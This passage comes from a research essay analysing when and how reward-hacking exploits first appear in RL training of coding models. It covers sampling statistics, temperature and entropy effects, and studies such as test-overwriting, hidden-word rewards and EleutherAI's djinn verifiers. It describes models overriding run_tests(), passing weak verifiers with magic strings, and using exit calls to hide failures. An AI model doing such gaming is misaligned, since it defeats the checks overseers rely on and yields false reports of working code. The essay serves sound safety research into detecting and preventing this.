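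Some evidence suggests that ordinary training already provides part of the knowledge. The original models in the UK experiment named the specific exploits in up to 7% of answers, without any synthetic documents. The ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could also recognise all three as reward hacks, but the test was easy because each question had only two options and the correct one explained the trick. Recognising an exploit from a description is much easier than thinking of it while solving a programming problem, which is what a model has to do to produce its first exploit.

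These experiments give the inheritance view limited support. They show that text can supply knowledge that RL later turns into a habit, even if the model almost never uses it beforehand, but not that the first exploits in ordinary training runs usually come from such text. To test that, researchers could keep the total amount of training text fixed, spread documents about exploits throughout pretraining, and vary their share from 10% down to a few parts in 100,000. They would then run the same RL several times on each model, including one that had read no such documents. If exploits appeared no earlier in models trained on a realistic share of these documents than in the model trained on none, descriptions on the web would be an unlikely source of most first exploits.

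## How rare can an exploit be and still be found?

Reading about an exploit may raise its starting rate from one tiny number to another. Whether that matters depends on how small the rate can be before training misses the exploit altogether. If each rollout has probability $p$ of containing the exploit, $n$ independent rollouts all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of sampling it at least once is therefore

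$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-pn}$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$. The chance reaches 50% at about $0.7/p$ rollouts, 95% at $3/p$ and 99% at $4.6/p$. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 rollouts needs about 700 rollouts for an even chance of discovery and 4,600 for near certainty.

### Overwriting the tests

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) includes a coding task that can be used to compare this formula with real training. The task consists of 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. Its loophole, which Deng and colleagues also used for most of their SimHack runs, lets the model replace the `run_tests()` function named in the prompt with its own. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing.

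In a first version of the experiment, posted in 2025, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Before training, the model exploited the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. At that rate, with 256 rollouts per step, the formula gives a 21% chance of an attempt in the first step and a 99% chance of at least one within 20 steps. Yet the exploit became common only after about 80 to 100 steps. Even at its initial rate, the model would have made about 18 attempts by step 80, so it probably found the exploit early and then took many steps to use it often.

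After training, the model exploited the tests in about 79% of its responses to new problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but defined its own test function anyway.

A model might define `run_tests()` because it thinks the prompt asks for it, so the researchers checked whether the model was misreading its instructions. The original model almost never exploited the tests, and neither did a model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed. The researchers also tried two clearer prompts, one meant to ensure the model knew that a test function should raise an error when a test fails, and another meant to ensure it knew that defining the function would override its own evaluation. The model still learned to exploit the tests within 200 steps under both prompts, though the researchers ran each only once.

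With the prompt about raising errors, the exploit rate reached only about 21%, so some of the original 79% may have come from poor test-writing. A programmer could write some of the exploits listed in the paper by mistake, such as test functions that print results without checking them and tests that match the model's own wrong answer.

### What the average rate hides

The 0.09% figure includes failed attempts, in which the model's program does not pass even its own tests. Those attempts earn no reward for passing, so the rate of rewarded exploits could be lower. If a third of the attempts succeeded, the chance of discovery would pass 50% by step 10 and reach 99% at step 60. If only one in ten succeeded, the chance would take 30 steps to reach 50%, and discovery could account for a good part of the delay.

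The formula also assumes that every problem has the same exploit rate, but success rates on ordinary tasks vary widely between problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that, on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, this chance falls more slowly because some problems have extremely low success rates.

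If exploits vary in the same way, an average of 0.09% could describe very different situations. In each row below, the average over the 992 problems is the same, and training goes through all of them once in 62 steps:

| How the exploit rate is spread | Chance of an exploit in step 1 | Within 20 steps | Within 62 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% on every problem | 21% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% on nine problems, zero on the rest | 11% | 94% | over 99.9% |
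| 89% on one problem, zero on the rest | 1.6% | 32% | over 99.9% |

Discovery takes longer when exploits are concentrated in a few groups, because several exploits in one group count as only one discovery and most other groups contain none. Even in the last row, the model would almost certainly find the exploit during its first pass through the problems, before the exploit became common in the real runs.

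Nor does $p$ stay constant, since every update changes the model. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group teaches the model something without containing a particular rare response. Let $\mu$ be the share of rollouts that pass, and $\tau$ the share that pass by using the rare response. For a group of $G$ rollouts, the probability is

$$(1-\tau)^G-(\mu-\tau)^G-(1-\mu)^G$$

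The first term is the chance that the group misses the rare response. The other two subtract the groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, since those produce no update. With 16 rollouts, a pass rate of 20% and a rare response at 0.09%, there is a 96% chance that a group produces an update but misses the rare response. That update makes the passing responses in the group more likely and can make the rare one less likely. Plyusov and colleagues studied rare correct solutions, but a rewarded exploit should behave the same way because the reward does not distinguish it from a correct solution.

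If an exploit becomes rarer during training, a run may never find it, however long it lasts. Suppose an exploit first appears in one in 100,000 rollouts and its rate halves every 50 steps. With 256 rollouts per step, an endless run would produce, on average, only as many exploits as 73 steps at the starting rate. The chance of ever seeing one would be 17%.

The chance of an exploit can also rise before the first one occurs. In the test-overwriting task, a program that solves the problem and also defines `run_tests()` normally earns the full reward. That reward could make the model more likely to write its own tests, and some of those tests will be weak enough to pass a wrong solution.

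### Runs that found the exploit and did not keep it

Wong and colleagues later extended training to 400 steps and repeated each experiment ten times. On the original problems, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training, exploits eventually outnumbered correct solutions in all ten runs. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time before training, this happened in six of the ten runs, and on average 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made little difference.

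The other four runs on the easier problems probably sampled the exploit. A 400-step run draws 102,400 rollouts, so even if the starting rate on the easier problems was twenty times lower, at 0.0045%, each run would have a 99% chance of at least one attempt. The exploit more likely failed to spread because correct solutions earned most of the reward.

When the reward gave partial credit for the fraction of tests passed, the first exploit did not appear noticeably later, but the time from the first exploit to takeoff was longer. The first 50 exploits received smaller advantages, probably because partial credit raised the average reward they were compared with. The overall delay was small and not statistically significant.

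These results help explain Deng and colleagues' finding that a higher starting rate does not always mean an earlier onset. Past a certain rate, the exploit turns up within a few steps in nearly every run, and the starting rate then matters mainly through its effect on growth.

### Hidden rewards for single words

Prime Intellect varied the starting rate more directly, using words instead of programs. It asked Llama 3.2 1B to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word. Each of six words had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 responses per step. The third column below multiplies the starting rate by 128:

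| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Expected uses in the first batch | Steps until half of responses used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

Prime Intellect reports that above about 1%, each doubling of the starting rate saved three to five steps. Below 1%, it says the relationship flattens. For example, "ocean" was 50% more common than "copper" but only one step faster. Prime Intellect attributes this to an early search phase that takes up most of the time at low rates.

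The data below 1% are too sparse to establish the shape of the curve. All six starting rates match whole numbers of hits in 640 samples, and the lowest three match one, two and three hits. If 640 was the sample size, the true rate for "Tuesday" could plausibly be anywhere between 0.004% and 0.9%, so "Tuesday" might not be the rarest word. If the measured rates are accurate, the curve seems to get steeper, since "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" but took more than twice as long.

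The wait for the first hit cannot explain most of the delay either. At its measured rate, "Tuesday" should appear about once every five batches, yet after 100 batches it was still in fewer than half of the responses. If there was a long search phase, it must have consisted of isolated hits that each changed the model only slightly.

Prime Intellect concludes that training will eventually amplify any word with a nonzero probability, and that a rare one just takes longer. This may not apply to code, because a word can go almost anywhere in a story, while an exploit must come in the right place in a program and also work.

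The reward was also partly additive. Prime Intellect's training score combines a visible reward for the task with a hidden one for the word:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\times\text{visible} + w\times\text{hidden}$$

Adding the word "therefore" raises the reward for any story, good or bad. But in the test-overwriting task, an exploit earns no more than a correct solution, so it doesn't increase the reward on problems the model already solves.

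The model may have been slow to learn to use "Tuesday" more because the word required a different kind of story than because it was rare. As the model learned to use it, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" rose by 12, apparently because the model moved to a kind of story in which a weekday made sense. Learning to use "copper" caused almost no such changes. Similarly, an exploit that fits easily into ordinary programs might spread faster than an equally rare one that requires a different kind of program.

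None of these words was very rare, which is the strongest reason for caution. An exploit with a frequency of one in a million would be about 1,600 times rarer than "Tuesday".

### One in a million, one in a billion

At such rates, the budget decides whether a run finds the exploit. The table applies the formula to several budgets, assuming that $p$ stays constant:

| Rollouts drawn | One in 10,000 | One in a million | One in a billion |
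|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 (200 steps of 256) | 99.4% | 5.0% | 0.005% |
| 102,400 (50 steps of 2,048) | over 99.9% | 9.7% | 0.01% |
| 5.3 million (10,400 steps of 512) | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 5.3 billion (a thousand runs of that size) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

The first row is the original test-overwriting run. The second is the size of a code-repair stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which typically converged in 40 to 50 steps. That stage used a language model to grade repairs, so it would have had different loopholes, but its size is realistic. The third is the run in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also included mathematics and logic, so it drew fewer than 5.3 million programs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports an even larger batch size of 8,192, with 16 rollouts per prompt. If the batch size counts rollouts, such a run draws a million rollouts in about 122 steps.

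A single team is therefore very unlikely to find a one-in-a-billion exploit by sampling from an unchanged model. But the exploit would probably turn up at least once in a thousand large runs, and a team that found it might then pass it on through distillation or published code.

Finding the exploit once may still not be enough. Suppose a run starts at rate $p_0$ with $n$ rollouts per step, and each rewarded exploit multiplies the rate by $m$. The first exploit takes $1/(np_0)$ steps on average, the next takes $1/(np_0m)$, and so on. The total time to takeoff is roughly

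$$\frac{1}{np_0}\left(1+\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{m^2}+\cdots\right)=\frac{1}{np_0}\cdot\frac{m}{m-1}$$

Takeoff takes twice as long as the first discovery if each success doubles the rate, and 21 times as long if each success adds 5%. In the test-overwriting task, the average wait for the first attempt was about 4.3 steps, so a 5% increase per success would put takeoff at about 91 steps, within the observed 80 to 100. Prime Intellect's three rarest words also took roughly 20 times as long to take off as to appear, from 18 times for "copper" to 26 for "ocean".

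This crude model ignores failed attempts, differences between problems and any decline in the exploit's rate between successes, and a higher learning rate would increase $m$. But it shows how long a "just slow" process can take. With 512 rollouts per step, a one-in-a-million exploit would first appear after about 2,000 steps. If each success raised its rate by 5%, it would need about 41,000 steps to take off, four times the length of the DeepSeek-R1 run. Prime Intellect's claim may hold for unlimited training if the rate does not fall in the meantime, but a real run can easily end before the exploit takes off.

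### What a count of zero can show

Experimenters sometimes report that a starting model never used an exploit in their samples, but the exploit's true rate could still be above zero. Drug researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule of three for this situation. If none of $n$ patients has the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is $3/n$. The rule follows from the discovery formula, because a rate of $3/n$ would produce zero cases only about 5% of the time.

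The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. Likewise, an exploit's true rate may be anywhere below the limit.

Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem in the test-overwriting environment. Finding no exploits in that many samples of one problem is consistent with a rate of up to 0.29%, about three times the average that Wong and colleagues measured. A problem with exactly that average rate would show no exploits 40% of the time. Finding none across all 992 problems, about a million samples, would lower the limit to three in a million, but only for the average over those problems. It would do little to rule out a new problem on which the exploit was unusually likely.

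*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this last difficulty by fitting a line to the ten highest measured risk scores and extrapolating to predict the worst case among many more prompts. Because the forecast depends on only ten values, it can change with the prompts sampled. Importance sampling, which oversamples the exploit and then corrects for the oversampling, can estimate rates too low for ordinary sampling to detect.

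Training also usually draws far more samples than an evaluation. Zero exploits in 1,000 samples is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would produce about 16,000 exploits in 5.3 million rollouts. To be 95% confident that a training run has at most a 5% chance of sampling an exploit, a developer would need about 58 times as many exploit-free evaluation samples as the run will draw. For a run of 51,200 rollouts, that is about three million samples, so doing the run and checking it for exploits would take less compute.

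An exploit missing from the starting model's samples could therefore still have been in its prior. If the exploit becomes common only late in training, that doesn't show that it originated in training, since the model may have been producing it occasionally from the first few steps. Researchers could check by saving every rollout and searching backwards from the point where the exploit became common to find the first time it was rewarded.

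The timing of that first exploit would vary between runs even if the exploit was inherited from pretraining. With a fixed starting rate, the wait varies by about as much as its average. At 0.09% and 256 rollouts per step, one run in five should have an attempt in its first step, while one in twenty should still have none after step 13. It would be evidence for trial and error if the first exploit consistently appeared much later than the starting rate predicts, after related behaviour had become more common.

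## Do temperature and entropy change when exploits first appear?

How often a model produces an exploit depends on both its weights and how the trainer samples from it. The same model may produce an exploit every few steps under some sampling settings and never under others.

### One unlikely token

Suppose an exploit depends on one decisive token, such as the first token of a stray exit call. At temperature 1 it has a probability of 0.1%, and a single alternative has the other 99.9%. Dividing the model's scores by the temperature $\tau$ raises the odds to the power $1/\tau$, so odds of 1 to 999 become

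$$\left(\frac{1}{999}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

If each rollout gives the model one chance to pick the token, a run with 256 rollouts per step would wait this long for it:

| Temperature | Probability of the token | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.001% | 390 steps |
| 0.7 | 0.005% | 75 steps |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 4 steps |
| 1.2 | 0.32% | 1.2 steps |

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 raises the probability by a factor of about sixty. The factor is larger if the exploit needs several unlikely tokens. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the line `os._exit(0)` would appear once in 250,000 attempts at temperature 1. If there is only one alternative token at each point, it would appear once in 31 million attempts at 0.7 and once in 39,000 at 1.2, a factor of about 800.

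Temperature matters less where the model is undecided. If an exploit token has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 and ten other tokens share the rest equally, its probability rises from 0.014% at temperature 0.7 to 0.22% at 1.2, a factor of only about fifteen. Temperature has no effect on an even choice between two tokens, so an exploit that requires ten such choices in a row has a probability of about 0.1% at any temperature.

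The survey *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) describes a minority of high-entropy "forking tokens", where several continuations are plausible. These are often words such as "because" or "however" that connect steps of reasoning. High-entropy tokens also tend to come early. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at each position in a Llama model's answers and found that the average fell as the answers went on. A decision to write its own test function, which a model makes while planning the program, should therefore depend less on temperature than a stray call in otherwise predictable code.

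### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Many trainers also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold a chosen share of the probability. Deng and colleagues used a share of 95% (a top-p of 0.95). In the first example, the alternative alone holds at least that much, so the exploit token's probability becomes exactly zero and it is never sampled, however many rollouts are run.

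Deng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which made the cut-off stricter. Sampling programs usually apply the temperature first, so a token with only one alternative would need a probability above 11.3% at temperature 1 to be kept. The required probability is lower when the model is less certain, because a token is kept as long as the probabilities of the more likely tokens add up to less than 95%.

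Exploits still came to dominate training under these settings. This suggests that every token of the first exploit was likely in its context, on at least one prompt, when the model sampled it, which would rule out a single very unlikely token as the origin. Deng and colleagues did not test this, but their main loophole makes it plausible. The prompt names a `run_tests()` function, and defining that function and filling it with a few weak checks are both ordinary ways to continue.

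This is evidence against the simplest version of trial and error, but not against the stronger version, in which the model combines familiar parts in a new way. Each part can be likely even when the combination is rare. Training can also raise a token's probability above the cut-off before the first exploit, for example by rewarding correct programs that happen to define their own tests.

Hu and colleagues ran their pytest experiments at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which excludes no tokens, so an unlikely token could have started an exploit there. *Thyme* (2025), a method for training models that write code to process images, drops the temperature to 0 as soon as the model begins a block of code, because a single misplaced space can break a program. The model then always writes the most likely next token, so all the variety in its code comes from the reasoning before it. An early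 exit could appear only if that reasoning had already made it the most likely continuation.

### How training uses up variety

The variety of a model's responses changes during training even at a fixed temperature, because training changes the scores that the temperature divides. Each update makes rewarded choices more likely and all others less likely. Researchers use the term entropy collapse when this continues until the model produces nearly the same response every time.

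The survey reports a simple relationship between average reward $R$ and entropy $H$ in earlier experiments:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Reward rises as entropy falls, reaching its maximum of $b-a$ at zero entropy. In such a run, most of the improvement comes from concentrating probability on fewer outputs.

An exploit that the model has not yet sampled is one of those alternatives. Suppose that at one point in a program the model chooses a loop 60% of the time, a sorting function 39.9% of the time, and an exploit 0.1% of the time. The loop earns rewards, and training raises its score by 3 relative to the other two. The loop's share rises to 96.8%, the exploit's share falls to 0.008%, and entropy falls from 0.68 to 0.14. The exploit was not penalised and became rarer only because the loop was rewarded first. At 256 rollouts per step,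 the average wait for the exploit grows from about 4 steps to 49.

The same process can keep the model using an exploit it has already found. If 99.9% of rollouts on a prompt are exploits, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain anything else. If one of those groups contains an honest solution, it passes too, so the model learns nothing from the group and honest solutions stay rare.

Both effects make early luck important. A model that samples the exploit in its first few steps may keep using it, while one that first finds a good honest method may never find the exploit. Repeated runs could therefore end very differently even though they started with the same probabilities.

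Models can recover from collapse. Golechha and colleagues saw the reward fall to nearly zero in several long runs, after which the models learned to exploit the tests again, more robustly than before. The researchers had no explanation for this.

### Changing the temperature during training

Yang and colleagues lower the temperature within each response, so that the model explores at the beginning and settles down towards the end. For token number $t$ they use

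$$\tau_t = \max\{1+\tau_{\max}-e^{t/d},\; \tau_{\min}\}$$

where $d$ controls the speed of cooling and increases during training. In their default setting for small models, $\tau_{\max}$ is 1.2 and $\tau_{\min}$ is 0.1. After 200 training steps, the formula keeps the temperature above 1 for about the first 190 tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 760. At 0.1, the token from the first example would appear about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

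Such a schedule should make exploits that begin with an early decision appear sooner, and practically rule out those that depend on a stray token near the end. It would have little direct effect on the growth of an exploit the model already uses. Yang and colleagues tested the schedule on mathematics, so these are only predictions for code.

Raising the temperature late in training, once entropy has fallen, should make a neglected exploit easier to sample again, but it does not necessarily stop entropy from collapsing. In *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a term to the training objective and tested the effect of the samples separately from the effect of the weights the update gives them. Entropy collapsed when they calculated the term from hotter samples reweighted to match the ordinary policy, but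 remained stable when they used ordinary samples weighted as if they had come from a hotter policy.

With that kind of reweighting, a higher temperature would help the model find a rare exploit sooner, but the average update towards the exploit would stay the same as at temperature 1. At temperature 1.2, the 0.1% token appears about 3.2 times as often, and the reweighting gives each appearance only 0.32 times the weight.

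### Rewarding variety

An entropy bonus changes the training objective instead of the sampling. It adds $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy to the reward, so the model loses some of its score by becoming too certain. If the trainer also uses the KL penalty behind the filter result, with strength $\beta$, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

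Without the bonus, the exponent on the starting probability $\pi_0$ is 1, which gives the filter result. With $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is one half, so the odds between two responses with the same reward become the square root of their starting value. In the earlier example, the honest solution starts at 30% and the exploit at 0.3%. If each is a single response, the odds of the exploit to the honest solution rise from 1:100 to 1:10, and the exploit's share of rewarded responses rises from 1% to 9%.

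An entropy bonus should therefore help the model discover exploits by keeping rare responses available, and it should help a rare exploit grow until it is about as common as the honest solutions. Beyond that point the bonus works against the exploit, because it also keeps the alternatives likely.

In practice, the entropy bonus probably has a much weaker effect. It also makes useless responses more likely, and these far outnumber exploits, so a large bonus would ruin training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that the bonus's role is less clear in training language models than in classical reinforcement learning. Some methods adjust the size of the bonus during training to hold entropy near a target. Others reward variety only at high-entropy positions, which would favour new plans over stray tokens.

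### The upper clipping limit

Group relative policy optimisation caps how far an update can move a token's probability. Let $\rho$ be the token's new probability divided by its probability under the model that drew the sample, and let $A$ be the rollout's advantage. The variant DAPO sets separate limits for decreases and increases:

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big\}$$

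Training stops pushing up a rewarded token's probability once $\rho$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. If $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.2, one batch can raise a token from 50% to about 60%, but can raise a token at 0.1% only to about 0.12%. If no update overshoots the limit, growing from 0.1% to 50% takes at least 35 batches when $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ is 0.2 and at least 24 when it is 0.3.

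Raising the upper clipping limit mainly affects how quickly an exploit becomes more common after it first appears, since the model must sample an exploit before an update can favour it. But a higher limit may also help the model discover exploits indirectly, by slowing the loss of variety in its outputs. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy.

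The limits have no effect if the trainer makes a single update on each fresh batch, because $\rho$ is then exactly 1. Golechha and colleagues trained on samples from a slightly older version of the model, so the limits could take effect.

### Larger groups and the KL penalty

Larger groups make a rare exploit more likely to appear in a given step, and Deng and colleagues saw earlier onset with them. But group size doesn't change the chance that any one rollout contains the exploit. In the two-token example, that chance is zero under a top-p of 0.95, so a group of 64 is no more likely to contain the exploit than a group of 16.

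A penalty for drifting from the starting model should slow the fall in an exploit's probability before the model first samples it, and limit the rise once training begins to reinforce it. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, describe the general difficulty that keeping the penalty limits exploration, while dropping it leaves nothing to control how far the model drifts.

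Golechha and colleagues tried four penalty values, from 0 to 0.1, on the larger Olmo model. The model learned to exploit the tests faster when the penalty was lower. The prompts in those runs hinted at the available exploits, so the result is better evidence about how exploits become more common than about how the model first finds them.

### What experiments on exploits have measured

Golechha and colleagues made the most relevant attempt to encourage exploration. They raised both the upper clipping limit and the group size for the models that had read about exploits. They don't give values for either setting in the text of their post, or a comparison that changes only one of them. More exploration may have been necessary for the Olmo models to learn the exploits, but it was not enough for GPT-OSS to do so.

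Khalifa and colleagues compared temperatures directly, but only in models that had finished training on the arithmetic puzzle:

| Model | Exploit rate at temperature 0 | Exploit rate at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first fine-tuned on a teacher's traces that included exploits | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by RL alone | 60.7% | 60.0% |

They suggest that fine-tuning followed by RL made the 7B model concentrate on a single stereotyped exploit, while RL alone left the 3B model with a broader range of responses. The figures do not clearly support this. A model that put nearly all its probability on one response would behave almost the same at both temperatures, as the 3B model did. The drop in the 7B model's exploit rate suggests that the exploit was its most likely response but that it still had others. The 3B model may have exploited the test on the puzzles it could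 not solve and answered the rest honestly, which would also give a stable exploit rate.

Both models had been exploiting the puzzle for much of their training by the time of these tests, so neither row measures the discovery of exploits. Sampling at temperature 1 also revealed few new exploits, since only 0.04% of the 7B model's exploits changed the puzzle's target, which was the 3B model's method.

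No published experiment appears to have varied temperature or an entropy bonus and recorded when the first exploit occurred. Deng and colleagues varied the learning rate, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, but list only one temperature and one top-p value. The closest sweeps in code measured something else:

- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on code at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and compared its coding performance and entropy.
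- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) used 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, but one of its rewards depended on the model's own token entropy instead of test results. The failure it tracked was a collapse of training, not an exploit of the tests.

Outside code, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted different biases in a grader and found that models began exploiting them between steps 68 and 478. Models started later on biases that were less connected with good answers during the first 60 steps. The study attributes the delay to a need for more exploration, but it varied the bias in this comparison, not the amount of exploration. The same pattern could arise if learning to give good answers also moves the model towards some biases and not others.

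A proper temperature sweep would help separate competing views of where exploits come from. If the first exploit depends on an unlikely token, it should appear dozens of times sooner at temperature 1.2 than at 0.7, and not at all under a strict top-p cutoff. If it follows from a series of ordinary choices, its timing should change much less. Experimenters would have to record the first rewarded exploit as well as onset. They could roughly predict its timing beforehand by measuring the starting model's exploit rate at each temperature.

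### The same variety finds honest solutions

A developer could try to keep exploits rare by sampling at a low temperature, but rare honest solutions would become rarer too. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that lower temperatures gave steadier entropy but worse coding performance, while higher ones risked an "entropy explosion", in which training becomes unstable. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues compared three fixed temperatures in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*. Their figures, averaged over six benchmarks, are:

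| Training temperature | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| 1.0 | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 39.6% |

The gains are small, and mathematics answers offer fewer loopholes than programs do, but the results still suggest that a low sampling temperature has drawbacks. On hard coding problems, these could include a greater risk from exploits. If a lower temperature removes the few genuine solutions, an exploit that does appear will be the only solution rewarded.

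Higher temperatures have a different drawback, because they damage long programs more than short ones. Suppose that at each position the model has a 0.1% chance, at temperature 1, of choosing a token that breaks the program, and one sensible alternative. The chance of getting through without a mistake is then:

| Temperature | Honest program of 200 tokens | Exploit of 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99% | 99.9% |
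| 1.0 | 82% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 53% | 97% |

An exit call can also hide mistakes later in the program. A wrong variable name after the call has no effect because that line never runs. A misplaced bracket would still cause a failure, because Python checks the syntax of the whole file before running it. Sampling at a very high temperature could therefore shift the rewarded responses towards short exploits, even if it made the model equally likely to come up with honest and exploitative ideas.

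Lowering the sampling temperature after the first part of a response, as Yang and colleagues do, would avoid much of this damage. It would also preserve variety when the model chooses its approach, including whether to write its own tests.

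## Are the first exploits accidents or plans?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look there for signs that the first exploits were planned. If these exploits come from tricks the model already knew, a trick might appear in the reasoning before it appears in the code. An exploit found by chance should instead follow reasoning that looks like ordinary problem-solving, with code that happens to pass.

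Neither inference always holds. A model can reproduce a trick from pretraining without commenting on it. It can also work out a new exploit step by step from what the prompt reveals about the tests, so a planned exploit need not come from pretraining. And a habit from before RL can look like an accident. The wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like honest attempts, but the models had been writing them at about the same rate before RL.

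### The djinn tests

EleutherAI built djinn, a library of coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own verifier, which is vulnerable only to that exploit. One verifier accepts the string "ERROR_CODE_42" as a correct answer to anything. Another gives the expected output to any function that accepts extra named arguments. A program counts as an exploit if it passes the weak verifier but fails a secure one. Every prompt includes a hint with enough information to carry out the exploit, disguised as something like a debugging log or a note about evaluation.

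EleutherAI first tried RL on these problems, mainly with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the weak and secure verifiers' rewards grew only a fifth as fast as the reward itself, even though honest bugs also widened the gap. If the models could easily find these exploits by luck, asking for them should have mattered less. But each exploit works only with its own verifier, so a lucky success on one problem helps little on most others.

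The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%, although it could evidently carry out many of them.

### Exploits without exploit-related words

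For a follow-up in 2026, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b by imitation instead of RL, partly because imitation gave a more predictable learning curve. The model learned from examples of one set of exploit types, and the researchers tested it on ten others. At several checkpoints (saved copies of the model), they searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts:

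| Checkpoint | Exploits searched | No exploit-related word | 95% range | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 30–95% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 49–74% | 74.0% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 12–23% | 41.0% |

EleutherAI concludes that the early exploits looked accidental and only later began to look deliberate. The first row provides almost no evidence for this, because it includes only four exploits and its "median" position comes from the single trace that contained such a word. The difference between checkpoints 15 and 44 is much too large to be sampling noise, unless many of the exploits came from a few problems and so were not independent.

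The word search may also miss plans. A model could write that the checker tests only for a certain string, then decide to include that string, without using any of the listed words. Imitation makes the later rows harder to interpret. If the training examples included reasoning about exploits, the model would have used more of these words because it had learned to write in that style.

The hints make some exploits hard to classify as accidents or plans. In about 10,000 attempts at checkpoint 1, EleutherAI saw only two exploits of the kinds it considers intentional. One required the program to contain the text "BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK". A model would not write this text by chance, but it could copy it from the hint after mistaking it for part of the specification, which would be neither a plan to cheat nor a lucky bug.

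### Why importance sampling missed the early exploits

EleutherAI's main aim was to estimate very low exploit rates by importance sampling, which oversamples a rare event and then corrects for the oversampling. If an altered model opens its reasoning in a certain way a thousand times as often as the original does, each exploit that follows that opening counts as a thousandth of an exploit. The estimate is

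$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $y_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$, $p$ is its probability under the original model, and $q$ is its probability under the altered one. $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise.

To get suitable openings, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits with the reasoning left out. When this copy was allowed to reason, it usually stated an intention to exploit the verifier. They gave the first words of that reasoning to the model under study, let it continue, and compared the resulting estimates with rates from ordinary sampling:

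| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Importance-sampling estimate | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 330 million | about 100,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 20,000 | 60 |
| 15 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 20 million | 90,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 3,200 | 35 |
| 44 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 83 | 5.5 |

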